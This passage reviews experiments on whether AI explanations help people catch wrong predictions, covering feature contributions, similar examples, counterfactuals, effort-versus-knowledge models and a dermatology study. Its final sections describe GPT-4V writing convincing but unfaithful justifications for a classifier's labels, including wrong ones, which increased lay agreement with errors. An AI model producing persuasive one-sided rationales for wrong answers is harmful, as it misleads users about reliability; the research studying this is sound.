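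A few participants relied on what they knew about AI. They discounted predictions that gave a lot of weight to gender, or said that models do badly on biographies with an unusual format. When shown examples of similar cases, most of them noticed if the AI had been wrong about those cases, which takes almost no knowledge of salaries or professions.

### Why examples worked better than contributions

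With examples as explanations, people got 71% of cases right on both the income and biography tasks, compared with about 60% on their own and 62.5% for the AI alone. With feature contributions, they got 61% right on income and 64% on biographies.

| | Cases | Right answers alone | Right answers with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, feature contributions | 130 | 95 | 114 |
| AI right, examples | 130 | 88 | 114 |
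| AI wrong, feature contributions | 78 | 31 | 16 |
| AI wrong, examples | 78 | 38 | 34 |

When the AI was right, people did equally well with feature contributions and with examples. When it was wrong, those who saw feature contributions got half as many cases right as they had alone. Those who saw examples avoided most of this loss but still did no better than they had alone. Nobody saw predictions without explanations, so the predictions themselves may have caused part of the loss.

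In 18 of the cases with feature contributions, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. In eight of these they said they were unsure, and in six they agreed with the explanation, sometimes after looking at only part of it. In the other four they accepted the prediction even though they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

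The display may also have kept people from forming their own view. One participant said that highlights made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading the biography. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a similar pattern from eye tracking. People looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge, but their acceptance of the AI's advice did not change significantly.

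Examples had a further advantage, which was that they showed the AI's mistakes on similar cases.

| AI's record on the two similar cases | Cases where the AI was right | Cases where the AI was wrong | Right final answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both | 93 | 33 | 9 |
| Right about one | 37 | 22 | 5 |
| Wrong about both | 0 | 23 | 20 |

In this sample, the AI was wrong every time there were two failures, and people nearly always acted on this warning. On the AI's other errors, they gave the right answer only 14 times out of 55 (25%), barely above the 21% with feature contributions. The 23 cases with two failures were somewhat easier, since people had already answered 15 of them correctly on their own, but they also corrected seven of their eight initial mistakes.

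Wang and Yin found that examples did worse than feature contributions. Chen, Liao and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had classified correctly, so participants didn't see misclassified examples, which could have warned them that the model might be wrong.

Feature contributions also gave a warning sign when their bars nearly cancelled out, but people rarely used it. By Chen, Liao and colleagues' rough measure, the bars nearly cancelled out in 41 of the 78 wrong predictions and 23 of the 130 right ones, so this was about three times as common when the AI was wrong. People gave the right answer on only 9 of those 41 errors, about the same rate as on the other errors. Few participants mentioned the pattern.

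Examples can also teach people about the subject. In one case, the AI labelled someone a teacher. A participant noticed that this person's biography and the two similar biographies given as examples all mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, and learned from the true answers that the people in both examples were professors. The participant correctly rejected the prediction.

Chen, Liao and colleagues expect examples to be particularly useful to people with little domain knowledge, who can still notice that the AI failed on similar cases. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% accuracy with examples. This is weak support, because people chosen for their low scores tend to do better the next time even without examples. They would also have reached 62.5% by accepting every AI prediction.

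The study is small, and Chen, Liao and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. They recruited through Twitter and the message boards of a large technology company. Nearly three quarters of the participants had graduate degrees, and the same share used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts. People like this may be quicker than most to suspect a model of bias or to notice its failures on similar cases. Thinking aloud probably made them more careful, and already having answered each case may have strengthened their opinions. The study is better evidence of the ways people reason than of how common each way is.

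### Mismatches that people explain away or exaggerate

Knowing more about a subject also gives people more ways to make sense of a bad reason. For one biography, the AI predicted "professor" but highlighted medical words. The participant first found this odd, then realised that the person could be a medical professor and accepted both the explanation and the prediction. That may well have been sensible, but someone who can think of an exception for every odd reason will never reject a prediction because of one.

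Participants also sometimes rejected correct predictions over small disagreements. In 95 cases where they saw feature contributions, both the AI and their own first answer were correct, yet they switched to a wrong answer in six. They mostly objected to details such as the exact weight of a feature, as when one complained that "the weight for occupation is not high enough". In the 88 comparable cases where they saw examples, nobody switched. People often know that occupation matters more than age but rarely know by how much, so a bar chart can lead them to judge numbers they have no real opinion about.

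A reason that people agree with can also mislead them. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had 607 laypeople decide whether to invest with borrowers, using personality traits and an AI's prediction of whether each borrower would repay. Some also saw how much each trait contributed to the prediction. High competitiveness counted against repayment, which matched what participants already believed. When the AI predicted that a highly competitive borrower would repay, people who saw the contributions overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. The AI was right in almost all of these cases. Its prediction already included the effect of competitiveness, which other traits outweighed, but participants seem to have counted it again.

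Overall, people with explanations made the better-paying choice 57.5% of the time, and people with predictions alone did so 63.1% of the time.

The same experiment shows that a false belief can survive an explanation. Before seeing any AI output, participants relied most on how agreeable a borrower was, although this trait hardly mattered in the model. They gave it less weight while the explanations were on the screen, but went back to relying on it once the explanations were gone.

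Experts showed a similar tendency. In a second study, Bauer and colleagues asked 153 people from the property industry how much location, a balcony and the local share of Green voters raised or lowered the price of a flat. Some then saw an AI's price predictions with feature contributions, and everyone stated their beliefs again. The experts' beliefs moved towards the contributions, and this pull was about 50% stronger when a contribution had the same sign as the expert's earlier belief. Agreement in sign made the pull about three times as strong for beliefs that experts held confidently, but made no reliable difference for beliefs they were less sure of.

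Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. But an expert who knows that balconies raise prices should be suspicious of an explanation in which a balcony lowers one, because that is the point of checking the reasons. Discounting a conflicting explanation is good judgement only if the belief is true, and the expert feels equally sure either way. The study measured changes in belief, not error detection, so it doesn't show whether this discounting was more often right or wrong.

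Agreement can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, people who saw an AI's explanations became more confident even when its predictions differed from the reference answers.

What experts learn from explanations can affect their later judgements. Bauer and colleagues' explanations concerned flats in Frankfurt and Cologne, where prices were higher in districts with more Green voters. Afterwards, the experts priced a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market. For a district with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations estimated €3,140 per square metre on average, compared with €5,141 among those who had seen only predictions. An expert who had learned to associate few Green voters with lower prices would probably see nothing odd in a model that did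 the same for Chemnitz.

### Reading more into an explanation than it says

Users sometimes object to a claim that the explanation doesn't contain. A counterfactual, for example, doesn't rank features. The counterfactual for the village house was that with 120 square metres, the estimate would have been below $600,000. A user might take this to mean that floor area mattered most to the model, and reject the estimate because they think location should matter more, even though the model may have relied mainly on location.

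*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied such misreadings by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning. They saw an AI's score for someone applying for a higher credit card limit, along with three explanations of the score. One was a set of curves showing how the score would change if a single feature varied and the others stayed the same. The interviewees usually read correctly what each explanation showed. When a question went beyond that, they rarely said they couldn't tell and instead made assumptions about how the explanation worked.

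| Explanation | What it shows | What people wrongly inferred | Interviewees (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | How far each feature moved this score up or down | Whether a higher value of the feature would raise the score | 4 |
| Counterfactual | The smallest changes that would produce a different score | Which features mattered most to the current score | 7 |
| Curves | How this applicant's score would change with one feature | Which features mattered most to the current score | 9 |
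| Curves | The same | How other applicants' scores would change | 9 |

If a feature lowered the score, that doesn't mean its value was too low, though the inference sounds reasonable. Suppose a model lowers its estimate for a house because the house dates from 1970. The contribution doesn't show whether the estimate would be higher for a newer house, an older one, or both.

Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct people's mistakes, although together they contained the answer to every question. People tended to settle on one explanation and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One interviewee wrongly ranked the features by the shape of their curves, saw that the feature contributions seemed to match that ranking, and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question did not reliably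 help either, because it never told people why their first reading was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows another explanation that can. They tested it with 316 people online, who later answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. One of the possible answers was "cannot tell from this explanation". Among people who had not used a chatbot, those shown feature contributions chose this answer on 28.7% of the questions where it was correct, and those shown curves on 16.4%. Among people who had used the full chatbot, the figures were 65.7% and 60.6%. Among those who had used a version that pointed out the limits of the explanation but offered no alternative, they were 49.7% and 34.3%.

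These are large gains, though people still got more than a third of such questions wrong. Participants took 16 minutes on average with the full chatbot and 10 without one. The study tested whether people understood the explanations, not whether they could catch a wrong prediction. Most participants also knew little about applying for a higher credit limit, so the study can't show whether domain knowledge helps people avoid these misreadings.

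Simpler explanations may not solve the problem. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested four kinds of explanation on 200 people. The kinds people understood best, including feature importance, were also the ones they most often over-interpreted. People who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

### Misleading cues that nobody suspects

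Even a knowledgeable person may miss a bad reason if they don't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained models to rely on irrelevant cues. For example, they added a hospital's tag to X-rays of young children's hands, so that a model meant to estimate bone age learned to treat the tag as a sign of youth. Other models learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Anyone can see that a hospital tag is irrelevant to bone age, but they have to think to check whether the model is using it.

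In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Some saw only predictions. Others saw heat maps of the important parts of each image, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or scores for how strongly the model responded to particular concepts. Only some participants knew that the model might be relying on an irrelevant cue.

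Without that hint, the median rating for models that relied on a cue was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations seem to have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. With the hint, only the concept scores brought the median down to 2. But somebody has to name a concept before this method can test for it, so a person who has never thought of the hospital tag won't ask for its score.

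Heat maps could also raise false alarms. In separate tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps often highlighted the tag even when the model wasn't relying on it, so a radiologist who objected to the tag could have been criticising a sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some methods may reveal unsuspected cues, but it scores the methods and did not test whether people notice those cues.

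Adebayo and colleagues' participants were auditing a model, which is a different task from verifying one prediction. An auditor is looking for a flaw that will cause errors somewhere, and may have to look through many images before finding one with a tag. A radiologist with a single X-ray has to decide whether the predicted bone age is correct for that child. If the X-ray has no tag, the flaw may not affect the prediction. If it has one and the heat map highlights it, the radiologist has good reason to distrust the model, but the prediction may still be correct.

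## Do users fail to check because they lack knowledge or because checking takes effort?

When an AI gives a bad reason for a wrong prediction, a user may accept the prediction because they don't know enough to see that the reason is bad, or because they know enough but don't think checking is worth the effort. If the problem is effort, designers can make explanations clearer and quicker to read, and employers can pay people more for catching mistakes. These changes will do little for users who lack the knowledge to recognize a bad reason.

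Two experiments seem to support opposite answers. Explanations reduced overreliance only on easy cases in one experiment and only on hard cases in the other.

### Easy and hard biographies

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reported the benefit on easy cases. Much as in the think-aloud study, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple model predicted the profession from the words in the biography. Of the participants, 103 saw only the model's predictions, and 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against each prediction.

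The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. Each participant judged nine of them without any AI output, then judged the other five with the AI's help, mixed in with 14 biographies that the AI had classified correctly. Participants never learned how accurate the AI was or whether their own answers were right.

Zhang and colleagues measured decision difficulty by how far unaided people disagreed. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

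*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8.

With five professions to choose from, the most popular answer must get at least 20% of the votes. The score *d* is therefore 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly among the five. If 60% choose the same profession, *d* is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5.

The easiest biography, with a score of 0.055, described a woman with a degree in elementary education who began her career at an elementary school. The AI called her a professor. The hardest, with a score of 0.611, described the founder of a centre that helps children overcome learning difficulties, partly through movement. The AI called her a psychologist, but the correct answer was teacher.

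The table shows how often a typical participant would choose the AI's wrong answer, calculated from the coefficients of Zhang and colleagues' statistical models.

| | Easy (3 biographies) | Medium (8) | Hard (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | 26% | 51% |
| AI's prediction | 21% | 48% | 74% |
| AI's prediction and highlights | 13% | 43% | 77% |

Explanations reduced agreement with wrong predictions on easy biographies, but this benefit shrank as difficulty rose (interaction *p* = .039), reaching zero at a difficulty of about 0.5 in the main model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against.

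The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. Accuracy followed a similar trend, but the interaction was not statistically significant (*p* = .118). At every level of difficulty, both groups agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often than people did unaided. On easy biographies, the increase was 17 percentage points without highlights and 9 points with them, but the increases did not differ significantly at any level of difficulty. Only three biographies counted as easy and three as hard, so one unusual biography could have affected the results considerably.

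Zhang and colleagues had expected explanations to make no difference on easy biographies, because people could decide those without help, and to increase overreliance on hard ones. They therefore developed their account of why explanations helped with easy decisions after seeing the results.

### What makes a biography hard

On the hard biographies, about half of the participants chose the AI's wrong answer before they saw any AI output. Zhang and colleagues had tried to avoid this by dropping biographies on which most of 12 volunteers agreed with the AI, but participants in the main study judged the hard ones differently from the volunteers. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on one of these biographies may have agreed with it from the start.

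Some of the answers the dataset counts as correct are also debatable. One hard biography describes a woman who studied psychology, took a doctorate in organisational behaviour and spent ten years as a professor of public policy at Harvard. The AI answered professor, but the dataset lists her as a psychologist. Another describes a doctoral candidate who studies how people form relationships online. The dataset lists him as a psychologist too, and the AI again answered professor.

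More knowledge of professions would not settle these cases, because the biographies leave out what the reader needs to know. A forester's knowledge would help with forest cover, though. Zhang and colleagues' experiment therefore supports the claim that people need some expectation of the answer before they can use an explanation to check it. Domain knowledge is one source of that expectation, but the experiment did not measure or vary it.

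The experiment did not test effort either. Zhang and colleagues assume that the biographies all take about the same effort and differ only in how many answers seem plausible. They contrast the biographies with puzzles that anyone can solve with enough work.

### Mazes that take longer to solve

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) used such puzzles to test the idea that people fail to check because checking takes effort. In its cost-benefit model, a person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it without checking. Each option takes some time and mental effort, and its benefit depends on the chance of being right and the value of a right answer. People choose the option that seems best to them, though not necessarily by conscious calculation. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes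 checking take much less time and effort than doing the task alone.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. They chose mazes partly because solving them requires no domain knowledge. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of unaided people in pilot studies. In most of the conditions with explanations, a highlighted line showed the AI's route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

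The first study varied the size of the maze. When people saw only the AI's predictions, they overrelied on them more in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 ones. Highlighted routes reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50-by-50, but had no clear effect in the smaller ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in the 25-by-25 mazes too.

The lack of a clear effect on easy mazes is weak evidence that there was none. The estimated reduction was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale for the hardest mazes and 0.16 for the easiest. But the plausible range for the easiest mazes ran from −1.68 to 2.17, so the true effect on them could have been as large as the estimate for the hardest.

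Other studies varied the explanation. People who got the route as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up", accepted more wrong answers than people who saw a highlighted line, and did no better than people who saw no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a version in which the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This comparison was exploratory and very small, but it suggests that people will reject an answer once they can easily see that it is wrong.

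In the fourth study, 114 people each solved some mazes for a bonus of one cent per right answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was higher. The higher bonus didn't add to their knowledge of mazes, so they must have been able to catch more errors than they did for one cent.

In the last study, people chose between a larger reward for working with only the AI's prediction and a smaller reward for also seeing a highlighted or written route. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. This ranking matched the researchers' predictions. Measuring how much people valued the explanations matters because a cost-benefit account can otherwise explain almost any failure afterwards, by saying that the task was too easy or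 the explanation too hard to read.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had less success outside mazes. They began two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia articles, in which people read one paragraph in the easy condition and five in the hard one. The effects looked small, and the researchers stopped early. They suspect the longer text added little effort because people could skim it for key words, and many participants did describe skimming, scanning or searching. The effort account still lacks clear support from a task that resembles ordinary work.

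The maze explanations were also unusually informative, because anyone who followed the line carefully would learn whether the AI's route was valid, much as with the certificates in the theory of verifiability. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques that make checking much less work than doing the task, and that "maybe we need to build some."

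### Knowledge that people leave unused

There is also evidence that people fail to use what they know about everyday subjects. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, estimating how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste.

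For a quarter of the meals, the AI overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing another one. A user could catch this error by noticing that, for example, the bread in the photograph was missing from the AI's list.

Some participants used what Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions, designs that push people to think before they accept advice. In one design, users gave their own answer first. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in a third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

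| | Found the main source of carbohydrate when the AI was wrong | Found it across all meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with explanations | 8% | 56% |
| AI with explanations and a forcing function | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people with ordinary explanations found the right ingredient 41 percentage points less often than people without any AI. Lack of knowledge can't explain this difference, unless the groups happened to differ in what they knew about food. Forcing functions reduced the gap by 19 points. About half of the people without AI also failed on these meals, and some of them probably lacked the knowledge, so lack of knowledge and the effort of checking can both cause failures on the same task.

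The experiment can't show how much harm the explanations did, because nobody saw the AI's suggestions without explanations. It also can't fully separate the effect of effort from that of anchoring. People who answer first have their own answer to return to, which may protect them even if they think no harder about the AI's answer.

Catching more errors did not make people more accurate overall. The figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the correct ingredient roughly 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing functions. Thinking harder seems to have led participants to reject some correct answers.

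The benefits also depended on how much participants enjoyed mental effort, which Buçinca and colleagues measured as need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions helped both the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves find the main source of carbohydrate. But only the higher-scoring half got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. Participants also tended to handle the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so users may resist the designs that help them catch errors.

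### How knowledge and effort combine

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put both influences into one formula. Let *P*<sub>AI</sub> be the chance that the AI is right and *P*<sub>H</sub> the chance that the person would be right alone. A right answer earns *γ*, a wrong one costs *β*, and working out the answer takes effort worth *λ*. A person who wants the best expected result accepts the AI's answer when

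*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ* ÷ (*γ* + *β*).

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort is worth 1.2 pence to the person. The last term is then 0.2, so someone with a 90% chance of being right will accept the answer of an AI that has only a 70% chance. They would be more accurate alone, but the extra accuracy would earn them no more than avoiding the effort is worth. Overreliance can therefore be a sensible choice for the user even when it is bad for the employer or the patient.

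Holstein and colleagues tested whether bonuses could reduce overreliance on AI among 180 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, a task that requires no domain knowledge. Some could earn a bonus for classifying an image correctly without the AI, but only when the AI had low confidence. They overrelied less and performed better overall than a group without bonuses. A smaller bonus on every image backfired because people pursued it even when doing so made them less accurate.

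A bonus can make up for the effort of checking, but it doesn't give people more knowledge. Under the formula, once the bonus offsets the effort, people should follow their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more likely to be right. For a layperson judging forest cover, that is probably still the AI's.

The formula leaves out the option of checking the AI's reasons, but it is easy to extend to yes-or-no questions. As before, let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the share of right predictions the user accepts after checking and *r* the share of wrong ones they reject. If checking costs *c*, it is worth the effort when

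(1 − *p*)*r* − *p*(1 − *a*) > *c* ÷ (*γ* + *β*).

The left side is the share of cases in which checking corrects an error, minus the share in which it turns a right answer into a wrong one. It depends on how well the user can tell good reasons from bad ones, which in turn depends on domain knowledge. The right side depends on how hard the explanation is to use and how much a right answer is worth.

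Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and users earn 10 cents per right answer. A forester who rejects 60% of the wrong predictions and 5% of the right ones fixes 0.12 answers per case and spoils 0.04. The net gain of 0.08 right answers is worth 0.8 cents, so the forester won't bother checking if the effort is worth 1 cent. Halving the effort or doubling the reward would change that. A layperson who rejects 20% of predictions at random fixes 0.04 answers per case and spoils 0.16, a net loss of 0.12. Simplifying the display cannot make this worthwhile, and a higher reward would increase the money lost.

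This largely reconciles the two experiments. Everyone given a hard maze knew the rules and could recognise a line that crossed a wall, so whether they checked depended on effort and reward. But readers of a hard biography had too little information to tell whether the highlighted words were good reasons for the answer, so reading the highlights more carefully would not have helped them.

It is less clear why explanations seemed to help with easy biographies but not with easy mazes. Perhaps there was less room for improvement on the mazes, since Vasconcelos and colleagues used an easy maze only if all six people in a pretest had solved it. With easy biographies, people who saw only the prediction chose the AI's wrong answer about a fifth of the time. Both results are uncertain enough that the difference may also be due to chance.

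### Tests that bring in both

More recent experiments come closer to testing knowledge and effort together. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, which according to the guidelines means sincere, specific and directed at effort rather than ability. GPT-4, a language model, gave verdicts that were right 80% of the time. It could also highlight parts of the praise, give written reasons or do both.

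The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer in cases where the AI was wrong.

| | Tutors | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict, highlights and written reasons | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Tutors followed fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts than people recruited online, but they also rejected more of its right ones, and their final answers were less accurate overall. Their experience seems to have made them more willing to disagree with the AI, but no better at knowing when to. They were also no better at judging praise without AI, with an unaided accuracy of 69.6% across all cases, compared with 71.4% for the online group. Everyone had taken a short lesson on effective praise beforehand, which may have removed the tutors' advantage.

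The results also suggest that spending longer on explanations is not enough. Participants took 6 or 7 seconds per case with the verdict alone and 10 to 13 seconds with an explanation, but highlights did not reduce overreliance and written reasons increased it. Perhaps people spent the extra time reading the reasons and did too little to test them. Each person saw only four AI errors in each condition, so the figures for particular explanations are imprecise.

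*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also separates knowledge from effort. Before seeing the AI's solution to a science or mathematics problem, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem given more time, or could not solve it. Effort should matter most for the middle group. But everyone earned the same 25 cents for each correct judgement, so the study can't show whether a larger reward would have made them check more carefully. Those who said they knew the answer immediately also had to give it before they saw the AI's, which works like one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing functions, so if they judged the AI's solutions more accurately than others did, knowledge may not have been the only reason.

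Payment does not always have the effect it had in the mazes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which raters could earn a bonus. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgements still did significantly worse than raters without help, but those who saw only search results and evidence did not. The bonus may have been too small to change how people worked, but the difference between the groups suggests that seeing the AI's conclusion discouraged raters from weighing the evidence.

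None of these experiments varies knowledge and effort independently, which would require teaching some participants about the subject and paying some of them more. Raees and Papangelis argue that studies of reliance need to measure both domain expertise and the effort a correct decision takes. Researchers could use a forest cover task to separate the two by teaching half the participants which trees grow at which elevations, offering half of each group a large bonus for accuracy, and showing explanations to half of each resulting group. If lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, the bonus should help only participants who have had the lesson use the explanations to catch errors. If effort is the main obstacle, the bonus should also help participants who haven't.

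### Explanations for people who could answer anyway

Explanations seem to have little purpose if they help only people who could have answered without them. For example, a person who knows that an elementary school teacher is not a professor doesn't need highlighted words to tell the two apart.

Some people who can answer a question alone don't do so once they have seen the AI's prediction. On the easy biographies, unaided people chose the AI's wrong answer 4% of the time, compared with 21% for those who had seen its prediction. The highlights may have helped some people return to a judgement they would have made on their own. But if this were the only benefit, it would be simpler to ask people for their answers before showing the prediction.

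Users who are able to answer a question themselves may still need a lot of effort to do so. Almost anyone can eventually solve a 50-by-50 maze, but that takes much longer than following a line drawn through it to see whether the line crosses a wall. However, Fok and Weld consider the maze an unusual case.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a more ordinary use, supervising large numbers of easy decisions. In content moderation, for example, an AI might sort thousands of posts while a person looks for obvious mistakes. If the AI made 500 errors on easy posts, and moderators responded as participants did to the easy biographies, they would accept about 105 of the errors when they saw only the AI's decisions and about 65 when they also saw highlights. Moderators who judged every post without the AI would make the same mistake on about 20 of those posts.

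Highlights would therefore have to save a lot of time to justify the extra errors. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether they do, and explanations made people slower in the tutoring study. The AI was also wrong on about a quarter of the biographies that participants judged with its help, so they did not have to stay alert through thousands of correct decisions.

A moderation team would also need to know which posts are easy for people to judge. Zhang and colleagues measured this by having well over a hundred people judge each biography, but doing that for every post would defeat the purpose of automating moderation. The AI's confidence is easier to obtain, but it shows how hard a post is for the AI, and a person may easily judge a post that the AI gets wrong.

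## Do fluent explanations from language models remove the need for knowledge?

A list of feature contributions can show that a patch's elevation pushed a prediction towards spruce and fir, but not why elevation matters. A language model can add the reason, for example that spruce and fir do well in the cold at high altitude. Someone unfamiliar with Colorado's forests could then see that 2,300 metres, which is low for the area, is a poor reason to predict them.

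Chen, Feng and colleagues' proof that explanations can't help people who know nothing about the task covers only explanations that come from the predicting model alone. It doesn't rule out help from a language model, whose explanations can contain facts about the world because its training text includes a great deal about forests.

A language model can also produce facts in support of a wrong prediction. To justify a prediction of spruce and fir at 2,300 metres, it could leave out elevation and write that these trees favour cool, shaded slopes and that this patch gets little sun at noon. Both statements might be true, but a newcomer, unlike a forester, would not know that elevation usually matters more.

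A fluent explanation therefore exposes errors only if it tends to look worse when the prediction is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in five cases out of six, and a lay reader finds its explanations convincing for 95% of right predictions and 90% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a convincingly explained prediction is wrong is

(0.90 × 1/6) ÷ (0.90 × 1/6 + 0.95 × 5/6) = 15.9%.

The figure was 16.7% before the reader saw the explanation. The reader has learned almost nothing about whether the prediction is right, but may well feel better informed.

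### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations on 623 people with no medical background. Participants judged whether each skin photograph showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They first took a short lesson on the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs that includes asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours.

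Everyone judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right on 10 of them. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. A second also saw a heat map of the important areas, and a third saw similar images with the same diagnosis. The last group got a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Some people in each group answered alone before seeing the AI's prediction, and the table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw it.

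| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

When there are only two possible answers, agreeing with the AI makes people more accurate when its prediction is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Compared with a confidence score alone, the written explanations increased the shift towards right predictions by 4.8 points and towards wrong ones by 6.5 points. The explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI but no better at choosing when to agree.

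The evidence that language-model explanations had a larger effect than confidence scores is only moderate. Neither the extra gain when the AI was right (*p* = .18) nor the extra loss when it was wrong (*p* = .11) was statistically significant by itself. The gap between gain and loss differed significantly between the two groups (*p* = .03), but their overall improvement in accuracy did not (*p* = .10).

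These participants had also given their own answer before they saw the AI's. Answering first seemed a promising safeguard in the experiments on flats and meals, but here it did not prevent a loss of 21 points.

### When the explanation does more harm than good

The written explanations produced the biggest overall gain because the AI was right so often. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, the expected change in a person's accuracy is

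language-model explanation: 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) = 34.5*p* − 21.1

confidence only: 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*) = 23.2*p* − 14.6.

At the AI's actual accuracy of 83.3%, these come to 7.7 and 4.7 points, which, apart from rounding, match the results for all cases. The two lines cross where 11.3*p* = 6.5, at an accuracy of 57.5%. Below that, people would do worse with the language model's explanation than with the prediction alone.

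| AI's accuracy | Change with confidence only | Change with language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| 57.5% | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 83.3% | +4.7 | +7.7 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |

At the crossing point, though, both kinds of help already leave people less accurate than they were alone. The bare prediction starts to help when the AI is right 62.9% of the time, and the explained one when it is right 61.2% of the time. On these figures, people would do best with the explanation if the AI's accuracy is above about 61% and without the AI otherwise, so the bare prediction is never the best option.

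That conclusion assumes that people would react the same way to a less accurate AI, although they might grow wary after a few obvious mistakes. It also counts all changes of answer equally. If being talked out of a correct diagnosis matters more than about three times as much as being talked out of a wrong one, people would have been better off without this AI, whether or not it gave explanations.

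Missing a melanoma is usually worse than worrying about a harmless mole, but the AI's help mainly reduced false alarms. It raised accuracy on ordinary moles by 11.1 points and on melanomas by only 0.5, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

### A reason for any diagnosis

An image classifier separate from GPT-4V made the diagnoses. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's label, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the label to a lay person using the ABCDE rule, listing only the signs it was certain of. The explanations were not faithful, because GPT-4V could point to an irregular border but had no information about whether the classifier had used it.

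As Fok and Weld argue, an unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer if it presents evidence that would look different had the answer been wrong. These explanations gave only reasons to accept the label. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the classifier misclassified an unusual-looking but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. A participant could see some asymmetry in the photograph and had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign.

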